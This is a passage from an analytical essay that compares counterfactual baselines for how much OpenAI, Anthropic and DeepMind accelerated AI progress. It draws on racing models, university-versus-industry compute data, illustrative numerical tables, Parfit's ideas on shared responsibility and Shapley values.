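- Google gains only 10 by launching the chatbot, which may not be worth the cost and the embarrassment.
- A newcomer that could take over the whole business would gain 70.
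- Once a newcomer has launched, Google's profit might fall to 20 if it does nothing and to 45 if it responds. Launching is now worth 25 to Google.

The last case follows Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 reply to Arrow. They showed that a monopolist that would otherwise lose its monopoly can have more reason to innovate than a newcomer. Together, Arrow's argument and theirs explain Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT rather well, without assuming that anyone there became more or less responsible.

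Arrow's argument explains much less about AGI. If AGI would be worth 1,000 a year, Google would gain 940, nearly as much as the 1,000 a newcomer would gain. The argument therefore supports the view that Google alone would have been slow to sell chatbots, but it gives little reason to think that Google would have been slow to build AGI once its leaders believed it was within reach. However, popular chatbots may have helped convince them, in which case a delay in chatbots would also have delayed AGI.

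### Why Google would probably not have stayed alone

Even in 2015, OpenAI's founders saw dangers besides Google. Evidence from the trial shows that Musk and Altman wanted to build AI more responsibly than both Google and Facebook. Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind before Google did. Brockman reported in February 2016 that Facebook's research lab had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, and that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. These companies clearly had their own reasons, independent of OpenAI, for wanting AI researchers.

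Facebook's desire to hire researchers doesn't show that it would have trained enormous language models. It matched GPT-3 in size in May 2022, but with a model that its researchers had designed as a copy of GPT-3. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, Facebook released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew it after three days because it generated false information. Facebook was therefore more willing than Google to let the public try such models, but without OpenAI it might have had nothing to copy.

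Microsoft had a stronger motive. In September 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, largely because it wanted researchers to use its cloud service and software. It dropped a condition that OpenAI promote its products after Musk objected. In June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead. Scott said Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of one of Google's language models because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Microsoft invested in OpenAI the next month.

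One can read that email in two ways. Microsoft was so worried about Google that it would surely have spent heavily to catch up, with or without OpenAI. But it was also years behind and chose to pay someone else to do the work. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would probably have become a serious rival to Google sometime in the 2020s, but later than it did.

China's government announced in July 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musk sent the news to his co-founders and predicted that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Chinese companies did train models of GPT-3's size from 2021, but only after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 that it could be done. In this baseline, they seem more likely to follow Google than to challenge it first.

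Google's own researchers were the people most likely to end its monopoly. Cohere, Character.AI and Adept, all with founders from Google, existed before ChatGPT, and Mustafa Suleyman left Google in 2022 to start Inflection. Google's caution tends to undermine its monopoly in this baseline, because the slower it moves, the more of its staff have the same reason to leave that Shazeer and De Freitas had.

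The people who left needed money, and investors' excitement about GPT-3 helped them raise it. But Brockman had already found in January 2018, more than two years before GPT-3, that there was a "very large appetite" for investing in a company that might build AGI within ten years. He was reporting on his own fundraising, so he may have been optimistic. If OpenAI had never existed, Musk would still have feared Google and could still have paid for an AI programme at Tesla, which he proposed in 2018 as an alternative to OpenAI.

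The forecast that Google would have held the field alone is believable until about 2020 and less believable each year after that. By 2026 Google would most likely have faced at least one rich competitor. Anyone who uses this baseline to claim that OpenAI sped up AI by many years has to explain why Microsoft, Facebook and Google's own former staff would all have stayed out of the field for that long.

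### A model of one firm and many

Economists have begun to use formal models to study whether it would have been safer if Google had stayed alone anyway. The best-known model is in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's word for a catastrophe that hits everybody.

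When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. A single firm has nobody to overtake, so it can put more into safety.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which reaching AGI is worth the risk to the firm that gets there. With more firms than that, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

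In a simplified example with invented numbers, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, and every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.

| What happens | Value to one firm with few rivals (20% risk of doom) | Value to one firm with many rivals (30% risk of doom) |
|---|---|---|
| The firm reaches AGI first | 80 − 60 = 20 | 70 − 90 = −20 |
| A rival reaches AGI first | −60 | −90 |
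| Nobody reaches AGI | 0 | 0 |

With many rivals, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that expects somebody to build it loses 20 if it wins the race and 90 if a rival wins, so it keeps racing. In this example, the firms pass the critical number when the risk of doom exceeds 25 percent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. It finds a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose from it.

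The NBER result depends on several assumptions. The firms must believe that coming first is enormously valuable, and money spent on safety must be money not spent on speed. If safety research also makes models more useful, as RLHF did, safety and speed conflict less. The most important assumption for judging OpenAI is that the pool of resources is fixed. Some of OpenAI's resources did come from Google, including Sutskever, but Musk's donations and Microsoft's supercomputer did not, so OpenAI enlarged the pool as well as dividing it. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI forward. They also lower the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raise it when there are more.

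A small change in assumptions can reverse the effect of adding firms. Polborn, who co-wrote the NBER paper, found in an earlier model of dangerous competition (2025) that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further ones make everybody less reckless. In both models, danger rises when a second firm enters, so both imply that founding OpenAI made the race more dangerous if Google would otherwise have been alone. They differ on the effect of later entrants, so they have opposite implications for Anthropic, which joined a race that already had two leaders.

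Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on how much rivalry speeds things up. This model covers only the last stretch of development, from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and how much to leave for customers. It has two reasons to go faster than would be best for all the labs together:

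- It wants to win the commercial prize from its rivals.
- It bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, because a catastrophe also destroys what the other labs have.

Three racing labs get through this stretch in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed one rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent. A company that owned all three labs would not have the racing labs' reasons to hurry, so Google alone should behave more like labs following the joint rule.

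Much of this enormous gap comes from Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent are illustrative figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan then sets the strength of the rivalry so that three labs choose to race at that speed. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the rivalry explains a smaller part of the difference in risk. If the stretch would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of rivalry in the model makes labs choose the assumed level of research. The calculation is best read as showing that rivalry could matter a great deal near the end, not as an estimate of how many years were lost because OpenAI was founded.

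Gan also finds that adding labs makes each one race harder, provided the total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own danger, each lab may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

All these models assume that a firm counts a catastrophe as a loss. A monopolist indifferent to catastrophe would have no reason to spend on safety. If Musk reported Page's view accurately and Page had set Google's policy, the reassuring result for a single firm would not apply. Hassabis, who signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, fits the models' assumption far better. The baseline therefore depends as much on which of them would have set Google's policy as on the number of firms.

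### Slower arrival, and power in one company

If Google had been alone in the field, AGI would probably have arrived later and somewhat more safely, but one company would have controlled the results. Two people might even have controlled them, because Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes at Google's parent company. A company with the only AGI could do the work of a large part of the economy, and governments might come to depend on it for defence and administration. Customers and voters could not then easily turn to someone else.

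The trade is simple to write down, although nobody knows the numbers. Let *a* be the amount by which Google alone lowers the chance of catastrophe, *b* the amount by which it raises the chance that one company gains lasting control, and *w* how bad such control would be compared with catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving aside everything else, Google alone is the better world if

*a* > *w* × *b*

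Someone might think lasting control by one company would be half as bad as a catastrophe, and expect it to be 20 percentage points more likely if Google were alone. For that person, Google alone would be the better outcome only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 points. In his May 2015 email, Altman in effect set *a* at zero, because he assumed AI was coming anyway and did not consider that a race might make it more dangerous. With *a* at zero, any risk of one-company control is enough to justify founding a rival. Critics tend to leave out *b*, the added risk of one-company control.

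A monopoly might also be easier for outsiders to control than a race. A government that wanted to slow AI down would have one company to supervise, with no rival ready to take its place. But it would need time. The United States sued Google over its dominance of internet search in 2020, and a court did not rule that the company had broken the law until 2024. If Google had developed AI slowly, governments might have had that time, as long as a hardware overhang did not make the final stage too fast for them.

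Founding OpenAI did less to spread power than its founders had hoped. Within two years they were arguing over whether one of them should control it, and the others say they nearly accepted Musk's terms. After Musk and Altman testified, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI. Two companies with AGI are still a better safeguard against a dictatorship than one, since each can check the other, but the world has to get through the race between them first.

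In theory, a second lab need not cause a race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can sometimes improve matters, because private firms also slow down when a competitor is firmly committed to safety. OpenAI's founders wanted something like that. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that they were not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". But rivals must be able to rely on the commitment, and OpenAI had a for-profit arm by March 2019. Seven years later, a court dismissed the case over OpenAI's alleged nonprofit promises and did not decide whether OpenAI had made them.

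The original plan to share everything might also have helped. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their advances slow down to the pace they would choose together, since none of them can get ahead. Real labs publish late and withhold some work, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court records warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, if only for recruitment. The founders therefore expected to give up openness at the stage where, in Gan's model, it would do the most to prevent a race.

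## Baseline four: a slower field led by universities

In this baseline, AI advances only as fast as grants, graduate students and university computers allow. A professor applies for money, waits for a decision, hires two or three students and trains the best network the department's machines can handle. The group publishes everything it learns. Companies use the results in their products, but none pays for enormous training runs or outbids universities for their best people.

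AI research was once roughly like this. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among those that used the most computing power for their time, academic labs built about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found the same reversal in its count of state-of-the-art models. Universities produced most of them around 2012, but in 2022 they produced 2 and companies produced 25.

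### Why the estimated acceleration is so large

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chips, is usually taken to mean a doubling every two years. One can turn this gap into a rough estimate of the delay:

years needed = number of doublings × years per doubling

Suppose companies and universities start level in 2012. By 2022 the companies have had 20 doublings, which is about a millionfold increase. How long universities take to match it depends on their budgets:

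- If budgets stay flat and universities gain only from better chips, 20 doublings take 40 years. They reach the same scale in 2052, so the acceleration is 30 years.
- If the budget for the largest project also doubles every two years, computing power doubles every year. Universities get there in 2032, and the acceleration is ten years.

The gap would be wider for the largest models, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts their growth at about fivefold a year. None of the other baselines gives delays like these without strong extra assumptions.

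The calculation leaves out better methods, which let researchers do more with the same machines. But a field with small computers might have gained less from them than one would expect. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models, surveyed the literature on others, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models grow, above all the transformer. In their comparison with an older design, the transformer needed about an eighth of the computing power to reach a modest level of performance and about a 29th to reach a more demanding one. Universities with small computers could therefore have invented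 the transformer and gained fairly little from it.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for big models are extrapolations. The historical record may also be a poor guide to what a field with less computing power would have discovered. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Without that scale, they would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They would presumably have put more effort into methods that work on small machines, and nobody knows how much they would have found.

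One early success suggests that universities could have achieved a lot. In 2013 a Stanford team led by Adam Coates used ordinary graphics chips to build a neural network that roughly matched Google's best-known system for $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost (MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014)).

Critics can easily adopt this baseline without noticing. A critic remembers that AI was a quiet academic subject before DeepMind and OpenAI, sees a race today, and attributes the difference to the labs. That compares two periods of actual history and assumes that the earlier one would have continued if the labs had never existed. The assumption is tempting because the academic share of large models fell in the same years that the labs grew. Anyone who thinks the labs sped AI up by well over a decade either has to explain why companies would have refused to pay for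 large models for so long or is imagining a world without such companies.

### What would have to be undone

Universities would lead the field in the labs' absence only if the labs were the reason AI research moved into companies. But large companies were hiring the field's leading academics well before OpenAI existed, and DeepMind had little to do with that hiring.

Google started its deep learning project, Google Brain, in 2011 with help from Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. The project ran a network with a billion connections on 1,000 computers, and the network learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube images. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students published a network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Hinton had led an international group of academics funded by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.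 The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* recounts that Google, Facebook, Baidu and DeepMind later hired members of that group.

Baidu made the first offer, $12 million for Hinton and the students to join it. Hinton did not know how much the three of them were worth, so he set up a company and auctioned it to find out. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the bidding between Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu were still raising their bids when Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, because the three researchers wanted to work for Google. Google could also offer research at a larger scale. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, recalled asking Hinton whether he would like to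 run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's (MIT Technology Review, *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, 2014).

DeepMind was the only safety-motivated lab among the bidders. The price kept rising long after DeepMind dropped out, so the auction would very probably have ended the same way without it.

Other companies were hiring too:

- **Microsoft** went from four full-time deep learning experts to 70 in three years. Its head of research compared the price of a top expert to that of a star quarterback prospect, in Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014).
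- **Facebook** announced an AI lab on December 9, 2013, under Yann LeCun of New York University, who kept a part-time post there (Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*).
- **Google** offered $650 million for DeepMind, according to Metz and colleagues, while reports in January 2014 put the price at more than $400 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but decided he had to sell once the big companies began competing for researchers.
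- **Baidu** launched an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013 and hired Ng as chief scientist in May 2014 (Baidu (2014)). It planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new lab and development office in Silicon Valley.

A few companies could quickly hire away the field's experts because there were so few of them. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, estimated in January 2014 that the world had about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still graduate students. The next month, 22 months before OpenAI launched, Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) listed Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook as Google's rivals in "a new arms race". *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reports that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015 as they expanded in AI, four times more than in 2010.

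Of all these events, only the purchase of DeepMind clearly required a safety-motivated lab. The companies also had commercial reasons to want the researchers. Baidu began using deep learning for voice search in November 2012 and cut speech recognition errors by a quarter. It also increased its revenue by using neural networks to choose which advertisements to show. Anyone who imagines universities staying in the lead has to explain why at least four rich companies would have passed up such gains. This baseline falls far short of Tetlock and Belkin's test of minimal rewriting, because removing only the three labs leaves a world much closer to ours than to one where universities lead.

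But these companies were not yet trying to build AGI. Bengio said in 2014 that industry wanted to apply deep learning to its own tasks, which he thought were on the way towards AI but still far from it. The companies' later reluctance to pay for large models therefore gives critics who expect a long delay a better argument than the idea of a field run by universities does.

### How much the move into companies sped AI up

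The university baseline is the right one for measuring how much the whole move of AI research into companies sped things up. That total has two parts:

total acceleration = (university date − no-labs date) + (no-labs date − actual date)

The university date is when a milestone would have come in a field led by universities, and the no-labs date is when ordinary companies would have reached it without the safety-motivated labs. Ordinary companies account for the gap between those two dates. The safety-motivated labs account only for the gap between the no-labs date and the actual date. A critic who holds the labs responsible for the whole gap between the university date and the actual date is also blaming them for what Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu did.

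The total acceleration looks enormous against this baseline because universities today lag so far behind companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025 and one from a university.

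But today's universities are weaker than those in this baseline would have been, because companies have hired so many of their people. *The Future of Computing Research* (2016) reported that over the previous three years, twice as many new computing PhDs had gone into industry as into academia. If more of them had stayed, universities would have had more talent and probably a better case for large grants.

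The gap looks different when measured by the size of language models that anyone could download. In February 2022 the largest had 20 billion parameters and came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers (*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022)). Microsoft had trained a model with 17 billion two years earlier. So people outside the big companies were about two years behind in model size, at least while companies were publishing methods and showing that large models worked. Without that help they would probably have taken much longer.

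Universities publish their methods, which could have made this world faster than you would expect from the budget figures. Each group can build on the others' latest work, while companies that keep secrets have to repeat one another's experiments. Researchers quickly took up BERT, a language model that Google released openly in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Companies have since become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, whereas in 2020 about as many models had open code as unreleased code.

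Open publication would have sped up research most on methods that a university could test on its own machines, but it would also have helped companies. Any rich company could have read the universities' papers and used the hardware overhang to train a much larger model than a university could afford. Companies could also have hired the universities' researchers. Coates, who led the low-cost Stanford project in 2013, was running Baidu's Silicon Valley lab a year later. Because openness would have made it easier for a company to take the lead, the field would have stayed slow and academic only if something held companies back.

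### A prediction and a standard

Governments could have tried to hold companies back, perhaps by limiting the size of training runs or stopping the largest companies from buying AI start-ups. Or they could have paid for a public alternative. Besiroglu and colleagues note that state-sponsored labs in China give researchers unrivalled money and computing power for large models, and that a French public organisation supported BigScience, an open-science project.

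Such a field might also have studied different things. Liang and colleagues found that academic papers tend to combine ideas in more unusual ways than industry papers, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies that observed a "narrowing of AI research" as industry's role grew. So a different path was possible in 2012, though there is little sign that any government was about to choose it.

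Hassabis would have kept AI in the lab for longer. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists could check each step. AGI might then have arrived "maybe 10 years later", though researchers could have built specialised medical systems along the way. Such a facility would have far more money than a field of small grants, and would be slow mainly because its scientists chose to be careful.

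Hassabis was saying how things should have gone, not how they would have gone without DeepMind. A baseline can be either a moral standard or a prediction. Evidence about Google's plans can show that a prediction is wrong, but the fact that Google would have raced ahead anyway does not refute a claim about what ought to have happened.

A driver doing 80 miles an hour where the limit is 50 and everyone else does 75 is going 30 over the limit but only 5 faster than the traffic. In the same way, AI could have arrived ten years sooner than it should have even if the labs brought it forward by only two. The ten years are measured against a standard for when AI should have arrived, so it is a mistake to present them as the labs' effect.

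People can still dispute this standard by asking what the extra years would have been used for, who would have suffered from the delay, and whether anyone could have brought it about. No single lab could have kept AI in universities, since Google would have hired Hinton whatever DeepMind did. Several governments acting together perhaps could have. This standard therefore counts against the whole industry and the governments that let it race. The case against the safety-motivated labs in particular is that their founders saw the danger earlier than most people. Hassabis said at Stanford that he was already very worried about a race 10 to 15 years ago.

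## One case worked through all four baselines with numbers

An example with two milestones shows how much the verdict on the labs can depend on which of the four baselines is used. One is a mass-market chatbot, which makes the public take AI seriously. The other is AI that automates AI research, after which progress may depend much less on the number of human researchers.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method and are not estimates. The one exception is the chatbot's actual date, 2022.9, which is late November 2022, about when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the example, automated research arrives at 2028.0, the start of January 2028.

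| World | Mass-market chatbot | AI that automates AI research | Acceleration of automated research | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 2022.9 | 2028.0 | | 5.1 years |
| No safety-motivated labs | 2026.9 | 2030.0 | +2 years | 3.1 years |
| Same labs, different founders | 2022.9 | 2027.5 | −0.5 years | 4.6 years |
| Google alone | 2024.9 | 2031.0 | +3 years | 6.1 years |
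| Slower field led by universities | 2030.9 | 2040.0 | +12 years | 9.1 years |

Each acceleration is the baseline date for automated research minus 2028.0. The dates fit a simple story for each world. Without the labs, ordinary companies start late, then catch up quickly using chips that have accumulated. Founders who don't worry about catastrophe release the same chatbot on the same day but reach automated research six months sooner. Google on its own sells a chatbot two years late, then moves slowly because it has no rival. Universities make slow progress throughout.

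### How the verdict changes

Compared with a world without them, the labs brought the chatbot forward by four years and automated research forward by two, which widened the gap between the two milestones from 3.1 years to 5.1. On these figures, people who care only about when automated research arrives should condemn the labs, while people who care more about preparation time should be grateful to them.

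If the comparison is with different founders, the labs do well on both measures. Automated research comes half a year later than it would have, and the interval is half a year longer.

The Google-alone baseline gives the opposite result. Compared with it, the labs brought automated research forward by three years and shortened the interval by a year. Some defenders grant that the labs sped AI up but argue that they also gave people more time to prepare. That argument holds if the alternative was several companies starting late on cheap chips, but not if it was one company in no hurry.

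Removing OpenAI and Anthropic delays automated research by three years, but removing DeepMind as well as those two delays it by a total of only two years. The delay is shorter because Microsoft, Facebook and others are forecast to compete with Google in the "no labs" row but not in the "Google alone" row. Subtracting one delay from the other therefore doesn't give DeepMind's effect.

The labs are responsible for only two of the twelve years in the university row, because ordinary companies would have reached automated research in 2030.0 without any of the labs. That row makes the labs look worse than any other row does.

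An advocate could pick whichever row suits the case and present it as the obvious comparison. Economists who assess regulations know this problem, since the costs and benefits of a rule depend on what would have happened without it. *Setting the Foundation* (2024), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines, lists the baseline among the choices that can profoundly affect the outcome of an analysis. Dale Whittington of the University of North Carolina argues that analysts should routinely use several baselines. This makes their assumptions easier to see and limits the bias that comes from choosing a single baseline strategically.

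The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, also recommends using several baselines when there is real uncertainty. It cites official guidance that warns against assuming technology would stand still without a regulation. If technology would probably have changed anyway, that assumption exaggerates both the costs and the benefits of the rule. A baseline that holds AI at its 2015 level has the same fault, because it attributes all later progress, both harmful and useful, to the labs.

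### Averaging over what might have followed

Showing the results for all four baselines makes it harder to hide a convenient choice, but people still want to know how much the labs probably mattered. An analyst can estimate this by choosing one baseline and averaging rival forecasts of what would have happened under it. Averaging the four accelerations gives 4.1 years, but this isn't a useful estimate because each baseline removes something different from history.

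Suppose that nobody founds OpenAI or Anthropic, while DeepMind still belongs to Google. A forecaster might think that one of three things would follow, and give each a probability:

| What follows | Probability | Acceleration | Probability × acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other firms compete with Google | 0.45 | 2 years | 0.9 years |
| Google stays alone | 0.50 | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| The field keeps to an academic pace | 0.05 | 12 years | 0.6 years |
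| Average | | | 3.0 years |

The acceleration figure for the competing-firms case comes from the "no labs" row, which also removes DeepMind. Using that row assumes that DeepMind's presence inside Google would not have changed the date. A careful forecaster would estimate separate dates for the competing-firms and academic cases.

The academic case has a probability of only 0.05 but contributes a fifth of the average. If the forecaster rules it out and scales up the other two probabilities so that they sum to 1, the average falls to about 2.5 years. If the forecaster instead raises its probability to 0.15, taking 0.05 from each of the others, the average rises to almost four years. Two people can therefore agree about what would most likely have happened and still differ by more than a year, only because one of them gives an unlikely case a higher probability. It is best to report the average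 both with and without that case.

An average can also hide whether the labs helped or hurt. With the same probabilities, they lengthened the interval between the chatbot and automated research by an average of 0.2 years, but none of the three forecasts is close to that figure. The labs added two years to the interval if other firms would have competed, removed one if Google would have stayed alone, and removed four if the field would have kept to an academic pace. Someone who cares about preparation time would learn much more from finding out whether Google would have had competitors than from the average.

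The "different founders" result has to stay out of the average, because it says nothing about a world without OpenAI. A fair summary would give it a sentence of its own:

- OpenAI and Anthropic together brought automated research forward by about three years, compared with what would have happened if nobody had founded them.
- The founders' worry about catastrophe made automated research come about half a year later than it would have under founders who were equally able but unworried.

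The actual date of 2028.0 already includes the effect of the founders' caution, so subtracting the half year from the three years to get a net figure would count that caution twice.

### When neither lab seems to matter

The three years are the effect of removing OpenAI and Anthropic together. Removing only one of them might do very little. Suppose that either company would have existed without the other, and that one such company was nearly enough to set off the race:

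- Without OpenAI alone, automated research arrives at 2028.2.
- Without Anthropic alone, it also arrives at 2028.2.
- Without both, it arrives at 2031.0.

Removing either company alone would have delayed automated research by only 0.2 years, so each can truthfully say that it hardly mattered. Removing both would have delayed it by three years. If we hold each company responsible only for its own effect, we account for 0.4 of those years and hold nobody responsible for the other 2.6.

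Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes were each enough, so removing any one of them changes little. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) discusses two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Parfit holds that an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. By that standard neither shooter harms the victim, because the other shot would have killed him anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly, and Parfit traces the absurdity to the assumption that an act can be wrong only because of its own effects. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

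Parfit then needs a rule for who belongs to the group. He counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This rule excludes Fred Astaire from the killers, even though the victim would also have lived if Astaire and both gunmen had acted differently. In the labs example, the smallest group is OpenAI and Anthropic. A critic can't add a small start-up merely because automated research would also have come later if all three companies had been missing.

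Parfit's argument assumes that the acceleration was harmful, which the dates alone cannot show. If it was, the two companies share responsibility for the whole three years, however little each added, and neither can excuse itself by saying "the other lab would have done it."

The answer changes if one company exists only because of the other. In another of Parfit's cases, one person tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second person knows this and can save someone else's life by doing something that will also kill the man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person should do it. The second person would not have killed the man if nobody had poisoned him, so the smallest group consists of the poisoner alone.

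Anthropic's defenders could make a similar argument. If its founders would never have started a company without OpenAI, then removing OpenAI removes both labs, and OpenAI alone is the smallest group responsible for the three years. Anthropic would still be responsible for the 0.2 years it added by itself. Its defenders would also need evidence that it did some good in return, as the second person in Parfit's case certainly did.

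Sometimes there is no single smallest group. Parfit imagines five people standing on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners when the weight of four would be enough. No one person makes a difference, but any two could prevent the rescue by stepping off. He admits that his rule needs an addition for such cases. The same problem would arise if any two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were enough to start a full race. Removing any pair would then prevent it, so a critic who blamed only OpenAI and Anthropic would need a further reason for leaving Google out.

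Parfit later withdrew the idea that we need to look at what people do together. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he distinguishes what would be right if a person knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what they have reason to believe. Judged by all the facts, the two shooters together acted wrongly, but neither did individually. Blame depends on what each had reason to believe. If neither knew that the other was about to fire, each tried to commit murder, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as a murderer.

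This later view is probably more useful for judging founders, who have to decide before they know what anyone else will do. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other lab will exist. The expected acceleration from starting a lab is then

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.46 years

If a lab is the only one, it brings automated research forward by 2.8 years, from 2031.0 to 2028.2. Even a 10 percent chance of being the only lab more than doubles the expected effect, compared with being certain that another lab would do the work. At a 50 percent chance, the expected effect is 1.5 years. So "somebody else will do it" is a good excuse only for a founder who had strong reasons to believe it at the time. OpenAI's founders could not have known in 2015 that Anthropic would exist six years later.

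Parfit also explains in his draft when to hold back even though others probably won't. If a person gives up nothing by holding back and there is any chance that enough others will do the same, holding back is the right choice because it might help and cannot hurt. If holding back requires a sacrifice, a person who does it alone makes things slightly worse, and the people involved need to know what the others will do. A founder who expects to lose influence over safety by staying out faces this second case.

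Other philosophers have disputed whether the mistake Parfit originally described is a mistake. Björn Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. An act's marginal contribution to an outcome is the difference it makes to whether the outcome happens, while an act is causally responsible for an outcome if it is part of how the outcome came about. If poison would have killed a man by evening, someone who kills him first is causally responsible for his death but makes no difference to whether he is dead by evening.

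Petersson argues that someone who blames individuals in such cases need not blame them merely for belonging to a group. An act belongs to the group because of its own tendency to cause the harm. A critic of the labs therefore can't rely on their being in the same industry, and should be able to point to something each company did that tends to speed AI up, such as training a much larger model or drawing in new investors.

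### Dividing the three years

Some people want a number for each company. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint effect by imagining that the parties join one at a time. It takes what each party adds when it joins, and averages this over every order in which they could have joined. Two labs can join in only two orders:

| Order of joining | OpenAI adds | Anthropic adds |
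|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, then Anthropic | 2.8 years | 0.2 years |
| Anthropic, then OpenAI | 0.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

Whichever lab joins first is credited with most of the effect, and each lab joins first in half of the possible orders. The two labs' shares add up to the full three years.

History suggests that the labs were not so symmetrical, because Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI before they started their own company. If Anthropic could not have existed without OpenAI, it adds nothing by joining first. OpenAI then makes both companies possible when it joins, and gets credit for everything:

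| Order of joining | OpenAI adds | Anthropic adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, then Anthropic | 2.8 years | 0.2 years |
| Anthropic, then OpenAI | 3.0 years | 0 years |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.9 years | 0.1 years |

One can also be unsure. If *p* is the chance that Anthropic's founders would have started a similar lab without OpenAI, then

Anthropic's share = 0.1 + 1.4 × *p*

and OpenAI's share is the rest of the three years. At even odds, Anthropic gets 0.8 years and OpenAI 2.2. Most of a dispute about how to share the blame therefore comes down to a question about a handful of people and what they would have done in 2021.

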